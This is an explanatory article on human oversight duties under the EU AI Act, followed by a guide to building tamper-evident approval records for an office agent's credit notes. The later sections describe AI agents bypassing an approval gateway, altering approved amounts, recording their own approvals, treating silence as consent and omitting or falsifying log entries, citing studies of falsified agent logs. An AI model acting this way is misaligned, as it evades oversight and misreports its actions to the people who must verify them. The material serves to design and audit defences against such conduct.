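A system log can show that the ranking tool scored 60 applications, but not whether anyone at the agency was able to question the scores. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 by requiring the deployer to choose those people and equip them for the job. Neither article requires a person to approve everything the system does. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act prohibits action until people have confirmed the result. The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed both articles but did not change their wording.

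### A design duty on the provider

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires that high-risk systems be designed so that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. A vendor could breach this duty if its ranking tool displayed a final order that nobody could question or change, even if every ranking were fair.

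Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter ranking clinic receptionists with criteria written for warehouse staff. Under Article 14(2), oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. So a provider that knows its scores disadvantage older applicants can't leave the fault for recruiters to catch.

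The vendor can build oversight measures into the tool, specify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might hold back a shortlist until a recruiter has opened it. A measure for the agency might be to compare rejected and shortlisted applicants each month. Either way, the vendor must identify the measure before the tool goes on the market, so a contract clause saying only that "the customer is responsible for human oversight" would not be enough. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the instructions for use give deployers the information they need for oversight, and the technical documentation contains an assessment of the measures.

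Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable the people assigned to oversight to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
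- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

For the ranking tool, interpreting the output correctly might mean knowing that a score of 38 out of 100 doesn't mean a 38% chance of doing the job well. A safe state might be one in which a half-finished ranking can't reach a client. A safe state is harder to find for an insulin pump, because cutting off the insulin can harm the patient.

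The Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. This is a weaker duty than some summaries suggest. VDE, for example, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. A warning on the screen might meet the Act's wording without changing how recruiters behave.

All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Suppose one version of the tool only sorts applications for a recruiter to read, while another produces the same scores but rejects everyone below 40 points overnight, before anyone at the agency has seen the rejections. The vendor of the second version would need stronger measures, perhaps holding the rejections until a recruiter has checked them in the morning.

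artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds some detail. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override itself, and it should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer to decide whether, when and how to intervene. For the agency, a notice that the tool could not read 14 of 60 CVs would be more use than a stop button with no indication of when to press it.

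### Oversight without approval of every action

The wording of Article 14 implies that some oversight happens while a system is running or after it has acted. A person can "interrupt" an operation only once it has begun, and "reverse" makes most sense for an output that has already taken effect. The special rule for biometric matches also supports this reading. It applies "in addition" to the ordinary measures and prohibits any action before people have verified the match. Much of that rule would be redundant if Article 14 already required approval of every action by every high-risk system.

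Some systems may still need approval in advance. If a wrong output causes serious, irreversible harm within seconds, a provider may find that no other measure is proportionate to the risk. That conclusion depends on the risks of the particular system, and it can differ between two functions of the same product.

A signature does not prove that oversight took place. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of an HR manager who signs off on the final hire after a tool has ranked the applications. Her signature would not change the tool's high-risk status, and it would do little to satisfy Article 14, because she sees only the successful candidate and perhaps a few rivals. If the tool wrongly ranked a qualified applicant 41st, nothing she sees would reveal the mistake.

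The overseer and the approver can therefore be different people. At the agency, recruiters might approve individual shortlists while the head of recruitment watches for patterns across hundreds of them. A recruiter's name on an approval record shows that she made a decision, but not that the head of recruitment has checked the tool recently.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 sets out the agency's own duties as a deployer. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system as the instructions require. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

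The Act does not define those terms, so the agency has to decide what they mean for its own vacancies. A competent overseer of the clinic rankings would know what a receptionist's job involves and what the score measures. Training would cover the tool's known weaknesses and how to stop it. Support includes enough time, since a recruiter with four minutes for 60 applications can do little more than accept the rankings.

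Authority may be the hardest of these to secure in a small firm. A junior recruiter might see that a ranking is wrong and forward it anyway, because the sales director has promised the client five names by noon. Although the software lets her override the ranking, she doesn't have the standing in the agency to do it.

McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly who this person is. The Act does leave the job title open. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The agency could assign the head of recruitment, several recruiters in turn or an outside contractor. It doesn't have to put the assignment in writing, but without a written record it would struggle to show who had the job on a given day.

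The vendor's instructions limit that freedom. If they call for a recruiter to review each shortlist, the agency can choose the recruiter and the hour, but it can't replace the review with a monthly spot check. The agency can therefore have a duty to approve individual outputs under the instructions, even though Article 14 contains no general duty to do so. The agency also has to ensure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, since overseers can't make up for a ranking of the wrong applications.

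Article 26(5) can require the agency to stop using the tool because of what it finds while monitoring it. Suppose that in February 2028, a few weeks after an update, the head of recruitment notices that none of the tool's last 25 rankings placed anyone with a career break in the top ten. Recruiters have been moving some of these applicants up by hand. She does not know whether the update caused the low rankings.

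The duty to suspend begins when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk in the Act's sense, so she doesn't need to know that it does before she acts. Finding the same gap in 25 lists would probably be reason enough. The agency must then stop using the tool and, without undue delay, inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. For a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

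Correcting each list by hand does not count as suspending the tool. The approval records from those weeks would help the agency by showing that recruiters reviewed the rankings, but they would also show how long its staff had been working around the problem. A firm that keeps detailed records of overrides therefore needs someone to read them, because they may otherwise become evidence that it should have stopped using the tool earlier.

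Financial institutions that are already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

### Two people for a biometric match

Under Article 14(5), the deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is because an incorrect match can harm the person concerned, according to recital 73 as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

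As an invented example, a football stadium uses cameras at its gates to find people whom a court has banned from matches. Assume that national law and data-protection law allow this. One evening's record might read as follows:

- 17:00:00: The system starts, using version 31 of the ban list, which contains 312 photographs.
- 18:42:10: Camera 7 captures a man's face, and the system proposes a match with photograph 118. The stewards receive nothing yet.
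- 18:42:41: Ana Ruiz, who operates the system in the control room, compares the two pictures and confirms the match.
- 18:43:05: Tom Maes, who works for the stadium's security contractor, compares them without seeing her answer and also confirms the match.
- 18:43:06: The system releases the match to the stewards at the gate.
- 18:44:20: A steward stops the man and asks for identification.
- 21:30:00: The system shuts down.

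Recital 73 allows this arrangement, because the two people may come from different organisations and one may be the operator. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its log, in which case the stadium would not need a separate signed form.

Article 12(3) requires the log to include the two names but not the times of the confirmations. Without those times, the stadium could not prove that the steward acted only after both confirmations. The record should also show that Maes could not see Ruiz's answer. The Act doesn't define "separately", but a second person who sees a colleague's "yes" before looking at the pictures adds much less protection than one who doesn't.

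If Maes had rejected the match, the stadium could not have acted on Ruiz's confirmation alone. The words "at least two natural persons" would arguably allow it to ask a third person and act if that person confirmed the match. But if the control room kept asking people until it got a second confirmation, that would defeat the purpose of the rule. A log of confirmations alone would not show this, so the stadium should record rejections too.

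The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That legal condition applies to all four areas, so a police force cannot exempt itself because it is short of staff one night. Unless the stadium is acting on behalf of the police, its own security checks are not law enforcement merely because a court issued the bans.

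The carve-out removes only the separate verification by two people. The rest of Article 14 still applies, as do the special rules in Article 26(10) for police who search recorded material for suspects or convicted offenders. They need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are using the system to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output. They must also record each use in the police file, even though a force that relies on the carve-out may have no second verifier to name.

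### The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3

Providers will look to prEN 18229-3, the companion to the draft logging standard, for more precise instructions. DIN published the English version of CEN's draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is more useful to the ranking tool's vendor than to the agency.

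The contents list of CEN's draft names three categories of oversight measure. It gives headings without the requirements beneath them, so the examples here rely on the ordinary meaning of the words:

- Retrospective review: the head of recruitment examines last month's rankings.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the tool warns a recruiter that it could not read a quarter of the CVs, and she stops the run.
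- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the tool's results throughout the working day.

None of the three headings is specifically about approval before each action, though the clauses may still cover it under one of them. The list is consistent with reading Article 14 as allowing several kinds of oversight. Another heading, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", suggests that the drafters considered systems that act too quickly for anyone to step in. Judging by the neighbouring headings, the provider's risk management has to address how much time overseers have to react and the risk that they are overloaded.

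The draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a fourth for bringing the system to a safe state. In ordinary language, a recruiter disregards a ranking by reading the applications in order of arrival, and overrides it by changing the order. If the tool has already sent a rejection, she reverses its effect by withdrawing the rejection and considering the applicant again.

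These three acts leave different traces. An override produces an old value and a new one, which the tool can log. The record of a reversal should include the original action, the correction and the time between them, because the applicant may have taken another job in the meantime. Disregarding a ranking may leave no trace, since the recruiter does nothing in the software. Counting overrides to measure her independence would therefore miss the times she disregarded the ranking, when she was most independent.

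For remote biometric identification, the list includes headings on technical ways to prevent unreviewed outputs and on mechanisms that keep reviewers independent. In the stadium, the first could mean holding back the biometric match until 18:43:06, and the second hiding Ruiz's answer from Maes.

Even a final standard may not settle the hardest question, which is how to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical tests that are resource-intensive. The Commission may give some direction. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, but guidance on the compliance duties is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Digital Omnibus requires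 the Commission's guidelines to cover both Article 14 and Article 26.

### AESIA's stricter reading

AESIA (2025) takes a more demanding view in its guide to human oversight (no. 6), which distinguishes three levels of control. "Human in command" always applies and means that people keep ultimate responsibility for the system and its critical decisions. With a "human in the loop", a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts on its own, and a person reviews the result afterwards and can reverse it.

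For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends a human in the loop, even when the volume of actions is high. It does not particularly recommend review after the fact, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. In its example of a system that proposes financial aid for families, an official reviews each application and sets the final amount. In another, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose the system proposes.

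This goes beyond Article 14, and the guide is not binding. AESIA's reasoning suits the recruitment agency's rankings, since an applicant rarely gets a second chance at a job that someone else has taken. But the guide also acknowledges that the volume of actions often makes it impossible to intervene in every one, and it does not explain how a firm should reconcile the two statements. If the agency has one recruiter and 3,000 applications a week, a rule that she must validate each score will lead her to approve them without careful review. Reviewing a sample carefully, with the power to stop the tool, might protect applicants better. The draft European standard recognises retrospective review as a category, so the guide may need to change when the standard is final. AESIA plans to update it as standards develop.

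The guide leaves the level of human control to the deployer and the technical mechanisms to the provider. That division is too simple when the provider's instructions already specify a review. The deployer can add more human control than the instructions require, but using less would conflict with its duty to follow them.

The guide's most useful advice on records, which applies at either level, is that the system should record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. For a shortlist, this means storing the tool's order next to the recruiter's, which shows what she changed. If the two are identical, the record doesn't show whether she studied the applications or just pressed a button. AESIA therefore suggests a "forced error" mode, in test environments only, that generates deliberate mistakes to see whether reviewers notice them.

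The guide ends with 32 suggested items of documentation, none of which is a record of who approved a particular output. Twelve of them name the deployer, including a document that explains the chosen level of autonomy and another that sets out the procedure for it. Eight others state what the system must support under the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. Such statements make sense for a ministry that commissions its own system. A staffing agency with 60 employees that buys a finished tool has little say over its design and would do better to start with the two documents on autonomy.

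### Oversight of the agency's applicant ranking

According to an article that the privacy professionals' association IAPP published before the postponement, deployers are likely to need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. This is sound practical advice, but the Act prescribes fewer documents than duties. In the table, "required" means that the Act calls for the record itself, and "useful proof" means that the agency or vendor must perform the duty but can choose how to prove it.

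| Oversight duty | Who bears it | Record that would show it was met | Status of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the tool so that people can oversee it (Article 14(1) to (3)) | Vendor | Assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation | Required |
| Enable overseers to understand the tool and interpret its scores (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)) | Vendor | Instructions for use that explain the tool's limits, scores and oversight measures | Required |
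| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)) | Vendor | Description of the warnings and training material; results of tests with deliberate errors | Description required in the technical documentation; test results useful proof |
| Let overseers disregard, override or reverse a ranking (Article 14(4)(d)) | Vendor | Log of the tool's order and the recruiter's order | Required if the vendor relies on these changes to control a risk; otherwise useful proof |
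| Let overseers stop the tool safely (Article 14(4)(e)) | Vendor | Description of the stop function; report of a test in which a stopped run sent nothing to a client | Description required in the technical documentation; this particular test useful proof |
| Use the tool according to the instructions (Article 26(1)) | Agency | Written procedure for recruiters | Useful proof |
| Assign people with competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)) | Agency | Dated assignment, training record, and a statement that the overseer may reject a ranking | Useful proof |
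| Monitor the tool (Article 26(5)) | Agency | Dated notes of each check and its findings | Useful proof |
| Suspend use and report a risk (Article 26(5)) | Agency | Notice to the vendor and the authority; note of who switched the tool off and when | Notice required; note useful proof |
| Review each shortlist, if the instructions call for it (Article 26(1)) | Agency | Approval record with the recruiter's name | Useful proof, unless the instructions also call for the record |

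## How to write an approval record that can be relied on

The AI Act doesn't specify any fields for a record of the March credit note, so the agency can design the record around the disputes it expects. The client, who expects €1,800, and the owner, who objects to any credit, both have reason to doubt the agency's systems, so it matters who writes each entry and who could change it later.

### One credit note, field by field

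On 24 March 2026 the agent reads the client's complaint and drafts a credit note for €1,200. It sends the draft to an approval service, a separate program that shows proposals to staff and stores their answers. The service gives the proposal an action identifier, ACT-5127, which the accounting software later copies into its own log.

The service stores the exact content proposed: client, invoice, hours, rate, total and the text that the client will read. A summary such as "credit for disputed hours" would not show whether the credit was for 40 hours or 60. Draft logging standards can omit such details. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, a draft on agent identity from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action requested, but not the details that determine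 its effect, such as the recipient.

The record lists the agent's version and the language model's version separately, because a vendor can replace the model without changing anything else. It also lists the policy under which the proposal went to a person, including the policy's version number. If the agency exempts small credits from review in May, the record of a March approval must still show the rule that applied in March. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed receipts that tie each action to the policy's version number and to a hash of the policy, a kind of digital fingerprint.

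One user name can refer to several identities. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions as they run, requires receipts to distinguish the person the agent acts for, the service account and the agent. If the action needed approval, the receipt must also show the approver, their decision and when they made it. At the agency, an account manager might have forwarded the complaint, while the finance manager approved the credit. Her role and spending limit at the time belong in the record because both may change later.

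AARM's list has no entry for what the approver saw. The agency needs one because the owner's complaint depends on what the approver saw. But an entry marking a document as "opened" shows only that it was on the approver's screen, and she may not have read it.

Her decision, any edits and her reason complete the human part of the record. She should give the reason when she decides. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists this kind of timeliness among the properties that make a record useful for judging a decision, not just for showing that someone followed a procedure. A reason written in May, after the owner had found the signed timesheets, would be much weaker evidence. The record ends with the outcome, taken from the accounting software, because an approved credit note can still fail, for instance if someone has closed the invoice.

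| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | ACT-5127 | Approval service |
| Content proposed | Credit note to the warehouse client on invoice 2026-0311: 40 hours at €30, total €1,200. Text: "Credit for hours not worked" | Agent |
| Hash of that content | 7c1e…a94b (shortened) | Approval service |
| Agent and model version | Office agent 3.4; language model release of 2 March 2026 | Agent |
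| Policy that triggered review | Credit policy, version 6, rule 2: a member of staff approves every credit note | Approval service |
| Approver | Eva Lind, user 014; signed in with password and security key | Sign-in service |
| Role and authority | Finance manager; credits up to €5,000 | Sign-in service |
| Shown to the approver | Draft credit note; client's email (opened); link to timesheets (not opened) | Approval service |
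| Decision | Accepted | Approval service |
| Edits | None | Approval service |
| Reason | "Client disputes 40 hours. Small amount, good client." | Eva Lind |
| Requested | 24 March 2026, 13:51:20 (UTC+1) | Approval service |
| Displayed | 24 March 2026, 13:56:05 (UTC+1) | Approval service |
| Decided | 24 March 2026, 13:58:10 (UTC+1) | Approval service |
| Executed | 24 March 2026, 14:02:33 (UTC+1) | Accounting software |
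| Hash at execution | 7c1e…a94b (shortened) | Gateway in front of the accounting software |
| Outcome | Credit note CN-0093 issued for €1,200 | Accounting software |

The owner can see from this record that Lind accepted the client's word without checking the timesheets. The record also helps against the client, because it shows that the agent proposed 40 hours and that Lind changed nothing. It can't rule out that a colleague promised 60 hours on the phone.

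### Four times and the clocks behind them

The four times show the order of events and how long passed between them. The request waited 4 minutes and 45 seconds before Lind opened it. She then had the draft on her screen for 2 minutes and 5 seconds before she decided, so she can't have spent longer than that reading it. The agent acted 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, and someone or something could have changed the draft in that time. A record with only one time, 14:02:33, would not show whether she had agreed before the agent issued the credit or clicked "accept" afterwards.

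A single timestamp can also be ambiguous. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format for agents, gives the example of a £500 payment whose log entry has one timestamp, 14:00:00.320, and a duration of 890 milliseconds. The entry's label indicates that it was recorded after the payment, but the next entry shows that the timestamp is when the payment started.

The times come from different machines, whose clocks may disagree. If the approval service's clock ran five minutes fast, the record would put Lind's decision at 14:03:10, after the accounting software had issued the credit. A slow clock is worse, because it can hide a violation. If she had approved at 14:05 and the clock ran ten minutes slow, the record would show 13:55, and she would appear to have approved the credit before the software issued it.

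Time zones cause similar confusion even when every clock is right. Suppose the approval service stores her decision in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as 12:58:10, while the accounting software stores local time. The agency was one hour ahead of UTC when the agent issued the credit note, but summer time began five days later, on 29 March, so the agency is two hours ahead when the dispute arises in May. An assistant who adds two hours instead of one gets 14:58:10, and it looks as if the agent issued the credit almost an hour before anyone approved it. In October, local times can also be ambiguous, because those between two and three in the morning occur twice on the night when the clocks go back.

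Storing the UTC offset with every timestamp prevents this, and Sharif's draft requires it. The draft also requires systems to synchronise their clocks and to raise an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. For an office that approves credit notes by hand, a tolerance of a second or two would probably be enough.

The agency can also prove that Lind accepted before the agent sent its request, without trusting any clock. The approval service generates a long random number when she accepts, and the agent has to include it in its request to the accounting software. Since nobody could have known the number before she accepted, a request that contains it must have come later.

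### Tying the approval to the exact content

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function in Sharif's draft, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two documents with the same SHA-256 hash.

When the approval service displays the credit note, it computes the hash of the content and stores the hash with Lind's decision. Every request from the agent to the accounting software must pass through a small program called a gateway, which computes the hash again just before the software issues the credit note. If the agent has changed €1,200 to €1,800 in the meantime, the hashes differ. The gateway blocks the request, and the agent has to ask for a new approval.

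The check works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. If the agent has its own password for the accounting software, it can issue credit notes directly. A comparison a week later would still reveal the change, but the client would already have the credit.

Any change to the text changes the hash, so correcting a spelling mistake requires a new approval, just as changing an amount does. The agency could leave text out of the hash only if that text doesn't matter, and the explanation a client reads for a credit may matter a good deal in a later dispute. If Lind edits the draft herself, say from 40 hours to 30, the service should store both versions and attach her approval to the hash of the edited one.

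Two programs can also write the same data differently, for example with the fields in another order, and get different hashes. Sharif therefore requires a published method that puts data into one standard form before hashing. The agency has to keep the content as well as the hash, because a hash can confirm that a document is the one Lind approved, but nobody can rebuild a lost credit note from it.

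Other proposals use the same mechanism. In one Internet-Draft on the IETF site, a signed "permit" fixes the exact request before the agent sends it, and a matching closure record shows what the agent actually sent. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a user approves a grant (a permission from a separate authorisation server) at 10:02:11 for an email to one recipient with one attachment, which the grant identifies by its hash. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logs a delivery to that recipient and computes the same hash from the attachment.

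### Hash chains

A hash protects one record. To protect the order of many records and reveal gaps between them, a log can chain them:

h(i) = H(h(i-1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the two strings are joined end to end. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on all earlier records. The first record has no predecessor, so the log uses a fixed starting value, h(0). Sharif's format stores the previous hash inside each record and then hashes the whole record, which has the same effect.

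To make the chain easy to check by hand, this example uses a toy hash function that divides the number by 97 and keeps the remainder as two digits. It would be useless in practice because anyone can find other numbers with the same remainder. The agency issues three credit notes, for €1,200, €450 and €800, and the starting value is 00. Later, an employee changes the second amount to €950.

| Record | Original input | Original hash | Input after the change | Hash after the change |
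|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: €1,200 | 001200 | 36 | 001200 | 36 |
| 2: €450, changed to €950 | 360450 | 95 | 360950 | 13 |
| 3: €800 | 950800 | 06 | 130800 | 44 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 13 for the second record, but the log still contains 95. If the employee replaces the 95 with 13, the third record no longer matches, because the auditor gets 44 and the log contains 06. If he also replaces the 06 with 44, every check succeeds. A hash chain alone can't prevent someone with full access from rebuilding all of it.

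A copy of the last hash, kept where the employee can't reach it, exposes the rebuilt chain. Suppose the agency emails the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening. The accountant has 06 and the log now ends in 44, so someone has changed something. The accountant needs only the hash and never sees the records. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the newest records, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A change the employee makes before the first evening email would still go unnoticed, so more frequent copies give better protection.

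*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same limit in PunkGo, a program that records what agents do on a personal computer. PunkGo stops agents from altering the log, but someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. Zhang's remedy combines special hardware with outside copies of the log's top-level hash.

PunkGo uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To prove that a record belongs to a log of 10,000, the owner needs to supply only 14 other hashes, or 448 bytes. With a chain, the auditor would have to process every later record up to the last hash. This difference hardly matters for a staffing agency with a few hundred credit notes a year. It might matter more that the agency could prove to the warehouse client that the client's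 record is in the log without revealing any other client's credit notes.

### Signatures and trusted timestamps

A digital signature adds proof of origin. The signer signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used and that the record has not changed since. An employee who rebuilds the log without access to the secret key cannot produce valid signatures for the new version.

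It matters whose key signs the record. Sharif's basic procedure uses the agent's key, which proves that the record came from software holding that key, but not that Lind agreed. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* has the agent sign first and a separate service sign over the result, so that neither can later change the record alone. For an approval, the strongest arrangement would be for Lind to sign the hash of the credit note with her own security key, so that even the administrator of the approval service couldn't forge her consent. AARM requires signatures that people can verify offline, so the client or a court could check one without relying on the agency's server.

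A signature doesn't prove when someone signed, because the signer controls the clock. RFC 3161, an internet protocol from 2001, solves this with an outside time-stamping authority. The agency sends a hash to the authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the credit note. According to Sharif, each request takes about 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the draft recommends batching. When records are chained, one stamp on the latest hash covers every record before it.

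A timestamp proves that the data existed at the stamped time. If the agency stamps its chain at 18:00, the token doesn't prove that Lind decided at 13:58, because she could have written the whole record at 17:30. Stamping each approval as it happens would narrow the gap between the decision and the stamp to seconds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, governs electronic timestamps. Under Article 41(1), as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*, a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". An ordinary timestamp is therefore admissible, but the agency may have to persuade the court that it is reliable.

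A qualified timestamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data is intact, so the client would have to produce evidence that the time was wrong. Better Regulation's *Article 42 Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps* sets out the conditions. The stamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes, use an accurate time source linked to UTC, and carry the signature or seal of a qualified trust service provider, or an equivalent.

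Using RFC 3161 doesn't make a timestamp qualified. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists the technical standards that give qualified providers a presumption of compliance with Article 42, and it refers to RFC 3161 for the transport of requests. But a company that runs the same protocol without qualified status issues ordinary timestamps. A qualified timestamp also doesn't show that the content is true. If someone invents an approval and has it stamped a minute later, the law presumes only that the invented record existed at that minute and has not changed since.

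### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Hashes, signatures and timestamps protect what is in the log, but they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether anyone changed the entries (integrity) and whether every event has an entry (completeness).

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March 2026 contains three emails with attachments, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. But the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

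Zhao also proves that the problem is general, under stated assumptions. If the agent sends two emails with permission and a third without, and leaves the third out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have written after sending only the first two. No method of reading the log can tell an auditor whether the third email was sent, even if the log is signed. To support a claim that every email had approval, the auditor needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the gateway's.

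Disproving the claim is easier, because one email sent without permission is enough, as long as the log of permissions is complete for that period. If part of that log is missing, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because permission may have been given and the record lost. In the example, the server's log for one hour disappeared during a storage migration, and the auditor should report that loss as a separate finding.

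Zhao wants the firm to restate its claim in a testable form before collecting any records. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who or what writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The agency might claim that, in March 2026, every credit note issued through the agent matched an approval that a signed-in member of staff had given beforehand for the same invoice and amount, under version 6 of the credit policy. An auditor would compare the approval service's records with the accounting software's list, in both directions. Any credit note without an approval would contradict the claim, but an unmatched approval might just mean that the software rejected the request.

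Zhao's emails are a teaching example and did not come from running an agent. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide measurements in *Hearsay*, a study of the software that runs an agent and usually also writes its log. They added a hash chain to one such program, aider, and made it falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

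Such gaps also occur without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply in which the model requests several actions at once, and it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, replies were missing from 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

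Reading the records more carefully didn't reliably reveal alterations. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers also compared another set of records with a second log, which their test environment kept outside the agent's software. This comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were programming tasks in a controlled setting, and the second log recorded traffic between the software and the model, not approvals. The exact rates won't carry over to credit notes, but having something to compare the log with should still help.

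A second record's independence depends on who is in the dispute. If the vendor claims that its agent never acted without approval, the agency's accounting software is a good check, because the vendor doesn't control it. The client has less reason to trust that software, since the agency runs both it and the approval service, perhaps with the same administrator. In a dispute between the client and the agency, the copy of the credit note in the client's mailbox is better evidence, and so is a timestamp from an outside authority.

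### How approvals go wrong and what the records show

If three people sign in as "finance", the approver field doesn't show which of them approved an action. In Zhao's example, nobody can say who sent the fourth email because the account is shared. Approvals from two devices within the same minute, or on a day when the supposed approver was on holiday, are signs of a shared account. A related problem arises when agents use a person's login. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, an article from a company that sells sign-in software, calls this an audit gap. Separate accounts for each person and each agent prevent both problems.

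Batch approval appears as many decisions in the same second, say 38 credit notes at 16:55:02, which isn't necessarily a fault. Zhao argues that asking people to approve actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, and that a batch remains checkable if the permission names the recipient and the hash of each document. The agency's record should therefore contain 38 hashes. If the agent adds a 39th credit note after Lind has clicked, the gateway blocks it because its hash is not on the list. If the record contains only "approved all", nobody can tell which credit notes the approval covered.

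An agent can also record its own approvals. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window. The agent logs the time and attributes the confirmation to a user, but the authorisation server has no permission that covers the email. AIMS states that confirmations like this "do not by themselves constitute authorization". An approval in the agent's log with no counterpart in the approval service is a sign of this problem. The user may well have clicked to confirm, but the only evidence comes from the software whose conduct is in question.

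When a user gives broad consent in advance, the record has a decision time earlier than the request and usually no hash of any content. Many agents are designed to work this way. Auth0 sells a service that stores a user's permission once so that the agent can act later without asking again, though the company concedes that this does not fully close the audit gap. Such consent may be reasonable for reading a calendar. If Lind agreed in January to "credits under €2,000", the agency should record a standing permission with a limit and an end date, not her approval of a €1,200 credit that nobody had proposed yet.

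If Lind is at lunch and a request expires after 15 minutes, a badly written agent treats no answer as approval. The record then has an execution time but no decision time, or it lists "system" as the approver. CIBA, the sign-in protocol that Auth0 describes, avoids this by sending the request to the user's phone and giving the agent the access token it needs only if the user approves. A refusal or an expired request returns an error. The agency can check its own set-up by letting a test request expire and seeing whether a credit note goes out.

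Mistakes are hardest to spot when several agents share a task. One might read the complaint, a second draft the credit note and a third issue it. If the first misreads 14 disputed hours as 40, Lind sees a tidy draft for €1,200 and approves it, and her record contains no trace of the mistake. Solozobov describes how the decision spreads across agents, the evidence ends up in separate logs, and nobody is clearly responsible. Solozobov also scores types of system on how well they can fill six groups of fields in a decision record. Systems with fixed rules fill five of the six, while systems of several agents fill none. These scores come from analysis with Solozobov's own scheme, not from tests of real systems, so the score for systems of several agents may be too low.

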